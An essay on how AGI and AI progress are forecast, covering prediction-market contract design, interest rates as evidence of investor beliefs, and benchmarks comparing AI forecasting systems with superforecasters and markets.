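Kalshi has a contract on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable work, but it leaves the definition to OpenAI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and Kalshi relies on the company to verify this. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) gives the official name, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", which is clearer than the title traders see. OpenAI might make that claim early to impress investors, or build such a system and call it something else. The contract also doesn't count systems built by other companies, such as Google or Anthropic.

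This makes the contract fairly easy to settle, but its price depends on both technical progress and one company's choice of words. Other forecasters have tried to specify what an AGI must be able to do.

### What would count as AGI

The crowd-forecasting site Metaculus has two questions that set tests for a single AI system. According to The Decoder, the tests in the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, include exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture. The system must also be able to explain how it works.

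The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). To qualify, a system must have general robotic abilities, do well on several tests of knowledge, and pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who ask difficult questions. It must meet all of these requirements, so an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not control a robot would not qualify.

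The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel used a definition based on jobs. A commercially available AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. No single test could check all of this, so the organisers asked when more than half the panel would agree that such an AI exists.

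| Forecast | Who or what decides | Latest value | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI's announcement | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 3, 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Listed tests | Median September 2027 (middle half of the forecast: September 2026 to November 2029) | Mid-2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Listed tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Mid-2026 |
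| LEAP experts | Majority of the panel | Median 2050 (2039 to 2065), if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Majority of the panel | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

People made all of these forecasts before AI settled two of the Millennium Prize problems in the autumn.

LEAP's date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have had the median answer to the other.

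### How much the definitions explain

The two Metaculus questions show the effect of a definition most clearly, because each has about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, many of whom are probably the same people. The median date for the question with harder tests is just over three years later than for the one with easier tests. In the surveys of AI researchers, a change in wording made a 69-year difference.

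The gap of about 20 years between Metaculus and LEAP is harder to explain. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. But it also covers every office job, limits the cost and requires a majority of the panel to agree, all of which should make the date later. An AI could pass a two-hour conversation test and several exams long before it could outperform good accountants, lawyers and architects at nearly everything they do.

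Different beliefs about the speed of progress probably explain some of the gap too. LEAP's experts were slow to expect longer METR time horizons, even though that question used a precise measure and didn't require them to interpret "AGI". Sarma and colleagues found that differing definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. The simplest way to separate the two causes would be to ask LEAP's panel the Metaculus question.

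Forecasts of different events can also match by coincidence. Interpolating between the quartiles on Metaculus gives roughly a 42% chance that its harder test will be passed by the end of 2029, close to Kalshi's 44% for an announcement of AGI by OpenAI. Neither figure is evidence for the other, because a company can announce AGI without building the capable robot that the Metaculus test requires.

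Even forecasts from the same site can conflict. The Metaculus crowd expects superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site expects a *general* AI. A planner who used both dates would therefore expect superintelligence before general AI. However, medians do not add up exactly, especially when the range is as wide as 8 to 117 months, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Some forecasters may also think that a superintelligent AI could arrive before good robots.

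Forecasts for the same question also move back and forth, which the definition cannot explain. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was that general AI would arrive in April 2030. The median moved to October 2033 by October 2025, then to November 2030 by mid-2026. Several hundred people joined during that time, so part of the movement may come from a change in who was forecasting.

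The forecast year also depends on the type of average used. A play-money copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria and has shown an expected year of 2036. This figure is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date, such as 2090, raises the mean much more than the median.

### Why distant contracts price poorly

A real-money contract has an extra problem when the event is far away. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a contract pays $1 at the end of the ten years if it does. Money in a safe account earns 4% a year. The contract will pay 50 cents on average, but 50 cents in ten years is worth only

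0.50 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $0.34

today. The other side of the contract also has a 50% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 34 cents too. Together they are worth about 68 cents, but traders have to put up $1 between them to create the pair.

If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 55, nobody gains by buying either, because each is worth only 34. Buying Yes is worthwhile only below about 34 cents, and buying No is worthwhile only when Yes costs more than about 66, so that No costs less than 34. Without interest on deposits, the price of Yes can therefore stay anywhere between about 34 and 66 cents, and no trader who holds the contract to the end profits by correcting it.

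In general, let p be the true chance and d the value today of $1 paid at settlement, which is 0.676 here. Traders will not correct a Yes price between

p·d and 1 − (1 − p)·d

The width of this range is 1 − d, or about 32 cents, whatever the true chance is. If everyone thought AGI had a 10% chance, the price could still be anywhere from 7 to 39 cents. A journalist who reported 39 cents as a 39% chance would overstate the traders' estimate almost fourfold. A ten-year contract on the quantum computer that HSBC fears would have the same weakness.

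Traders can sell a contract before the market resolves, so a trader may pay 45 cents for one hoping to sell it for 55 next month. That trader is betting on what other people will pay, which may have little to do with when AGI will arrive.

### Three remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on deposits. If traders earn the full 4%, they lose nothing by waiting, and anyone who believes the chance is 50% gains by buying Yes at 45 cents. Interest of 3% a year would still narrow the range of prices that nobody corrects from 34–66 cents to 44–56 cents.

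Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash in 2024. Without interest, its April price of 44 cents, with three years and nine months left, would have been consistent with any belief between 35% and 51%. Interest should narrow that range. The people with the strongest views may still stay away, because someone who expects AGI soon probably expects to earn more than 4% in AI shares. If they could earn 8% elsewhere, a ten-year contract with no interest would have a range of 23–77 cents, and 4% interest would narrow it only partly.

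Organisers can also ask about nearer milestones. Over one year at 4%, the range is only 48–52 cents, and forecasters soon find out who was right. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones for AI. However, it is difficult to connect a milestone to AGI. Suppose traders give a 60% chance that an AI will complete a certain month-long project next year. A planner thinks AGI by 2036 has a 70% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it does not. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, but the 70% and 30% are the planner's own estimates, not market prices.

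Milestones also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. The Metaculus crowd expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, to reach about 96.5 before 2027. Once scores are that high, further forecasts of them can reveal little about AGI.

A market can pay traders sooner, while still asking about AGI, by rewarding them for predicting a later forecast. For example, a contract could pay one cent for each percentage point of probability that a chosen crowd assigns to AGI by 2036 when asked a year from now. A trader who expects the crowd to say 55% would expect to earn about 15 cents by buying the contract at 40 cents. This should work if the crowd becomes better informed over time, because a well-informed crowd's forecast shouldn't move in a predictable direction.

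A crowd's forecast can also move in the wrong direction. A trader who predicted in February 2025 that the Metaculus median would move three and a half years later by October would have been rewarded, even though most of that change had reversed by mid-2026. Traders might also join the crowd and submit forecasts that raise their own payments. Fixing the crowd's membership in advance, as on a panel, makes this harder. Having the last contract in the series pay according to what actually happens also helps, because early traders then have to consider what later, better-informed traders will believe. LEAP's AGI question has no such link to actual events, since the panel's opinion is the outcome.

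### Contracts that cannot pay

Paying traders interest cannot fix a contract on human extinction, however high the rate. Someone who buys Yes loses the money if humanity survives and cannot collect if it does not, so the purchase is worth nothing to them whether they think the chance is 1% or 60%. Buying No pays in any future where someone is alive to collect. The price of Yes should therefore fall towards zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely.

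Play money and points do not give forecasters an incentive to report their true probability of human extinction. The Metaculus crowd gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If the site used Brier scores, a forecaster who stated probability q would receive a penalty of q² whenever anyone survived to calculate it, so the best strategy would be to answer zero. The 168 people who answered may well have given their honest opinions anyway.

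The problem is milder for smaller catastrophes. A contract on an AI-caused disaster that kills a tenth of the population could in principle pay out, but the exchange might have collapsed, or the winner might have more urgent needs than money. People who foresee the disaster would therefore discount the payout, and the contract's price would be too low.

A bet on human extinction can get round this by paying the pessimist first. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist agrees to return $180 in ten years if humanity is still here. At 4% interest, that $180 is worth about $122 now, so a sceptic who sees no danger expects to gain $22. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 30% expects the repayment to cost 0.7 × $122, or about $85, and so expects to gain $15. The bet works only if the sceptic trusts someone who fears extinction to keep $180 available for repayment.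 It is in effect a loan, which is why some economists look to interest rates for evidence of beliefs about AI.

### Traders with larger stakes elsewhere

The amount traded on an AGI contract can be very small compared with the wealth that depends on AGI. According to Struct, about 1,000 people traded a total of $358,000 on Polymarket's contract about whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025. A shareholder with $10 million in an AI company could lose $20,000 pushing up the price of such a contract and still profit overall if the resulting headlines raised the value of the shares by 1%.

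In most markets, other traders would profit by pushing the price back, but they might have no reason to on a ten-year contract that pays no interest. If the true chance is 50% and the shareholder raises the price from 50 to 65 cents, the new price is still within the range where traders gain nothing by correcting it.

Hedging can distort the price in either direction. A shareholder in an AI company might bet against AGI as insurance, because the shares would make them rich if it arrived. A translator who fears losing their job to AI might buy Yes so that the payout would offset their lost income. Neither trade shows what the person thinks is likely. Such trades may cancel out in a large market, but a single wealthy buyer can set the price in a thin one.

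### Interest rates as a forecast

Government bonds avoid several of these problems. They are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, and they pay interest. Their prices move as soon as investors change their minds, so someone who is right about AI can profit before it arrives.

In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would drive up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either such AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), considers two extreme outcomes, one in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction.

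Both outcomes discourage saving. People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have little reason to put money aside for 2040, and may want to borrow against their future wealth. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. Economists often summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, δ at zero, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the risk of extinction is 5% a year, the rate is 8%.

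Investors who see only a modest chance of either outcome would raise interest rates much less. Suppose investors see a probability q that a 30-year bond's final payment will be almost worthless to its owner, because everyone is either dead or enormously rich. They will pay only 1 − q times as much for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − q)/30. If q is 50%, the increase is about 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. If q is 10%, it is only 0.35 points, and yield changes caused by ordinary economic news could easily hide it. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors do not *expect* transformative AI than that they consider it impossible.

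Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries gave similar results. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the observations in the bond comparison are not independent of one another. There is also no past example of 30% growth in the world economy, so using the relationship to forecast AGI means extending it far beyond the data.

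They prefer bonds to shares because share prices are ambiguous. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and a risk of extinction would reduce it further.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares US government bond yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Long-term yields fell after the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

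Many other things move bond yields, so the researchers compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Random dates would produce a change this large about 4% of the time in a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and 13% of the time in a window twice as long, after adjusting for the number of different bonds tested. This assumes that companies choose their release dates independently, but one launch may prompt another. A second test, which allows for that by shifting the bond data in time, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%.

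The researchers also divided the releases according to whether the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. They expected Metaculus forecasters to react more slowly than traders, but used the shift as a rough guide to whether a model was better or worse than expected. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. For these, the first test gave 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13.

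Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily and nearly every trading day that year was close to a release. Removing any one release made little difference, but removing certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI companies, showed no clear pattern around the releases. If investors learned a great deal about AI from the releases, it is odd that the effect appeared in government bonds but not in Nvidia's share price.

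If the effect is real, it has the opposite sign from what Chow and colleagues would expect from good news about growth. In a simple version of the standard model, each release lowered either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would mean a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome also cannot fully explain the effect, because it would change the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion, but the ratio between those prices changed.

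Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download. The total effect of AI news on interest rates may therefore be smaller than the effect of either kind of release alone.

### Why the bond market might be wrong

Investors may not have thought much about AGI. In an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. The forecasting failures of 2026 make this explanation more plausible. Mathematicians and experienced forecasters were wrong by years about the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no obvious reason for pension fund managers to understand AI better. The reaction to model releases,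 if it is real, suggests that some investors are paying attention, but they could still be reacting far too slowly.

A well-informed minority may also be unable to move bond prices. Someone who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price if rates do rise. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about 25%. If the yield falls to 2% first, the price rises by about 34%, and the lender may demand more collateral than the investor has. Fund managers whose bet loses money for three years may lose their clients before it pays off. People who expect to be rich after AGI cannot borrow much against that expectation, because banks lend against current income and property.

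The more fundamental objection is that faster growth might not make bond buyers richer. Most workers own few shares, so if they expect AI to take their jobs while its owners collect the profits, they have good reason to save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), models households competing to own wealth before AI arrives, and finds that this could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. The direction of the effect on interest rates depends on who will own the gains and what they expect to do with them, and investors have no past example to learn from.

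Andrews and Farboodi discuss other ways good news about AI could lower yields. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so if most of the gains go to them, demand for safe assets would rise. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. The evidence for this last explanation is weak, because the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the releases.

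Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving also depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly made today's goods cheaper, people expecting it would want to spend now, since another car or meal would mean little to them later. But if it brought new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save as much as possible to afford them.

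Forces other than AI also move long-term interest rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Stephen Miran argued as a Federal Reserve governor that tariffs and other recent fiscal policy were putting strong downward pressure on the underlying real rate. Such a fall could hide a rise caused by AI. Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating how AI will affect interest rates.

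## AI systems as forecasters

Few traders would tie up money until 2040 to bet on whether colds will become half as common, but an AI system will answer the question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the system sold by FutureSearch, Dan Schwarz's company. It cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check these answers for years, so the evidence on AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve sooner.

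### From a question to a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the forecasting system of Bridgewater, a hedge fund. Ten copies of a language model first work separately on the same question. Each searches the news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and gives a probability. Single attempts are erratic, because a copy can miss an important article or start from the wrong historical rate. A supervising model then reads all ten explanations, identifies where they disagree, and runs more searches to settle the disagreements. The system uses the supervising model's revised forecast if that model has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten.

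Averaging helps because the Brier score, where lower is better, squares each error, so large errors count disproportionately. Suppose two attempts give 60% and 90%, and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625.

The last step moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. Bridgewater's team uses the same kind of correction as the organisers of forecasting polls, with the parameter *a* set to √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. The correction makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

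On 498 test questions, a single attempt had a Brier score of 0.118 and the average of ten had 0.114. The supervisor lowered this to 0.113, and the final correction lowered it to 0.108. The supervisor needed its extra searches to improve on the average. When the team asked a model only to weigh up the ten forecasts, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

### Level with the best people

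Those 498 questions came from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2024) with 1,000 questions, 200 of which people also answered. Expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. Each round now has 500 questions, half from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and half about data series such as share prices.

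A year later, Alur and colleagues reported that their system had caught up.

| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 | 498 | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 76 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Markets that settled in April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | – | 0.111 |

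The system's differences from the superforecasters and its lead in the live test are both too small to distinguish from chance. The 1,610 questions cover only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. They still show that market prices were more accurate than the system on a large set of questions about politics, economics and technology.

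By July 2026, several AI systems had likely matched the accuracy of superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill but does not prove it, and the institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

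Metaculus runs a separate contest against people it selects for their records, whom it calls Pros. In the spring 2026 edition, 173 AI systems ("bots") answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

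100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly equivalent to giving that outcome 49% when the Pros gave it 60%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, reports −0.26, which is effectively a tie. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

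Bots have also nearly matched the wider Metaculus crowd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, the site's summer tournament, and bots held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville works with Preseen, which enters these contests. A tournament has about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

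### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has repeatedly objected to how others present results on AI forecasting. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting. Their median date for AI beating the superforecasters' ForecastBench score was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that this summary left out reservations in the full report. Many respondents expected AI to win early because of how the test works, and did not think the win would mean much. One noted that organisers who test several systems every two weeks will eventually see one pass by chance.

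In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticised headlines based on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only data questions. At the time, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the benchmark's 100-point index. By August 11, Cassi's system led by 76.6 to 75.6.

The company's strongest objection is that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that real superforecasters discuss questions and update their answers. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest does not have this weakness, because the Pros in its spring edition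 answered new questions, had three days for each, and could read each other's forecasts and comments. They still beat the bots by only a small margin. Outdated human forecasts therefore cannot fully explain parity, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one model with the median forecast of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one superforecaster's. This objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

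### Leaked answers and copied prices

Bridgewater's team ran most of its tests after the events had happened, so its system had to search the news as if those events had not yet happened. This is difficult because a search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that was updated later and reveals whether the shares reached $190. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such a leak. Removing every result that an AI checker had flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The checker caught 16 leaks and missed nine in a sample the researchers read themselves, but leaks on this scale probably did not create the result. The live test rules out leaks completely, though it is small.

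Copying of market prices is harder to rule out. ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), shows how much the price helps on the benchmark's index, where a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50. The organisers' own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

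Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus says the 442 lost to the price the forecasters had seen, but the calculation uses a price from ten days later, which is harder to beat. In a fairer comparison, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone copying the older price. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored about five points higher than the copier.

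A planner whose question no market covers has no market price to give an AI system, and so should look for results from tests in which the system was not given prices. Without prices, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 on the 76 market questions, still better than the market's 0.097 (lower is better), so it was doing much more than copying the market.

### Forecasting science and technology

The evidence is less favourable on technical progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 advances reported between January 2024 and March 2026. The paper compares six models on advances that came after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ended.

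The models were fairly good at predicting how a problem would be solved. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, all six models were right only 45–53% of the time, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

These yes-or-no questions may be a poor test of forecasting. The researchers produced many of the false claims by altering real findings, so a model might have to decide whether a drug would strengthen painkillers in mice or leave their effect unchanged. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances that predated its cutoff and could have appeared in its training data, so an inability to forecast can't fully explain its failure on later ones.

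All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the advances. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2025 to 2030. A sensible forecaster might predict the end of 2027, but a collection that ends in March 2026 will include the breakthrough only if it comes early. Forecasts for that collection will therefore look too late even if the forecaster has no bias. One question avoids this problem. In April 2026, the researchers asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model predicted.

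When given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. But GPT-4o was already an old model, and the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but remembering some of the advances may still have helped them.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, describes a different test built from 98,000 AI papers. In one task, a model sees the earlier work that most influenced a new paper and has to write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model rates their similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, or 5.9 when it could search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the influential papers at random would have scored 4.3. GPT-5's modest success also depended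 on being given the papers that the researchers had built on, which a planner would not know in advance.

Planners would learn more from a forecast of which research topics will grow. Ajith and colleagues tried to predict how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change, but they tested only simple statistical methods, not language models. The best method explained 17% of the variation.

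AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Claude's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme case of a common error. Alexander also reports that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of some outcome, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved, but the institute is still preparing a new test.

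### When everyone asks the same model

Ten AI forecasts may contain little more information than one if they share the same mistakes. Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The typical error of an average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each of ten forecasts is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error to about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 9 points. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers about colds, but their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are accurate if their systems rely on similar models.

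Nobody has yet measured this correlation well for questions about technology, but some evidence suggests it is high. In a spring Metaculus survey of independent bot makers, the ten most successful respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. The six models in the CUSP study came from several companies, but all erred in the same direction on dates. When Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate a year of imaginary research, the papers were less varied than real ones and grew more similar over time.

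Shared errors are more dangerous when many organisations act on them. If HSBC and its competitors ask similar models when quantum computers will break their encryption, and all get a date five years too late, the whole banking system could be unprepared at once. A bank can reduce this risk by using models from different developers and keeping a human panel that forecasts before seeing the AI's answer.

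### Will AI replace the markets?

Schwarz expects people to turn to AI instead of prediction markets, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons. A user can ask an AI about anything at any time, without finding traders who care about the subject. The AI can also answer the question the user meant, whereas a market pays according to the exact wording of its rules, which some traders try to exploit. These are large advantages for planners, whose questions rarely attract much trading.

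The main argument for keeping prediction markets is that an AI system can find only information that somebody has made available. An engineer who knows that a component is late has no reason to tell a chatbot, but may profit from trading on that knowledge. Bans on insider trading weaken this argument in the case of public markets on AI releases, but specialists can still profit there by interpreting public evidence better than others.

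AI forecasters also use the prediction markets they might replace. When Bridgewater's team gave its system the market price, the system's score on the 76 questions improved from 0.085 to 0.075. Good Judgment reports that in a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market and reported relying heavily on market-based forecasts. If traders left the markets because people were asking AI instead, AI forecasters would lose one of their best sources.

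Where there is an active market, the best forecast may come from combining its price with an AI forecast. On the 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues got their best results by giving the price about two-thirds of the weight and their system one-third. The combination scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the market alone. With these weights, if the market says 40% and the system says 70%, the combined forecast is about 50%. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, found almost no added information from leading models across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Bridgewater's more elaborate searching may account for the difference. Either way, the market deserves more weight than the AI on questions like these.

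Markets also provide a single public number, while an AI's answer can change with the wording of the question or the choice of model. This is a weaker argument for keeping markets, because organisations can publish AI forecasts too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the probabilities and reasoning of three AI systems beside forecasts from experts and Metaculus. Readers can inspect the reasoning given for each AI forecast, which they cannot do with a market price.

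AI systems may change prediction markets more than they replace them. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that competitors with similar systems were already making further profits harder to find. People whose systems lost money are less likely to publicize their results. But if AI traders correct the obvious pricing mistakes, the remaining profits will increasingly go to people who know something the AI cannot look up.

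## Using AI forecasts in an investment decision

Suppose a software firm wants to sell banks like HSBC a service in which AI finds the outdated encryption in their programs and replaces it. The firm and its figures are invented. It has to spend $40 million now to be ready. If AI becomes good enough at this work by the end of 2028, the project will be worth $100 million, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. If p is the probability that AI gets there in time, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

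100p − 40

so the firm breaks even at 40%.

If the forecast falls from 60% to 50%, the expected profit drops from $20 million to $10 million, but the firm should still invest. An equal fall, from 45% to 35%, turns an expected gain of $5 million into an expected loss of $5 million. Managers should therefore work out their break-even point before they pay for a forecast, and check whether any plausible forecast would change their decision.

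Small errors around the break-even point also cost fairly little. If the firm invests on a forecast of 45% when the true chance is 35%, the mistake costs $5 million on average. If the true chance is 10%, it costs $30 million. So the firm should worry less about a price that is off by a few points than about one that is badly wrong, as forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were.

### Waiting or building in stages

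Most firms have options besides investing everything today and never investing. Suppose this one can wait a year, when new evidence will have moved the probability to either 80% or 20%. Waiting lets competitors in, which cuts the value of success to $80 million. If the probability today is 50%, the two outcomes are equally likely. At 80%, the firm invests and expects 0.8 × 80 − 40 = $24 million. At 20%, it spends nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $12 million on average, compared with $10 million for investing now.

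The firm could also build in stages. It would spend $10 million now on a small version, which keeps its place in the market, and another $35 million in a year if the probability has risen to 80%. Building in two stages is less efficient, so the total cost is $5 million higher. The expected profit is 0.5 × (80 − 35) − 10 = $12.5 million.

If today's probability is p and next year's will be either 20% or 80%, the chance that it rises to 80% is (p − 0.2)/0.6, because today's probability has to equal the expected value of next year's.

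| Probability today | Invest $40 million now | Wait a year | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20 million | $16 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $12 million | $12.5 million |
| 45% | $5 million | $10 million | $8.75 million |
| 35% | −$5 million | $6 million | $1.25 million |

With these options, a fall from 45% to 35% no longer matters, because the firm should wait in both cases. A fall from 60% to 50% now matters, because investing everything at once is tied for best at 60% but is the worst of the three options at 50%.

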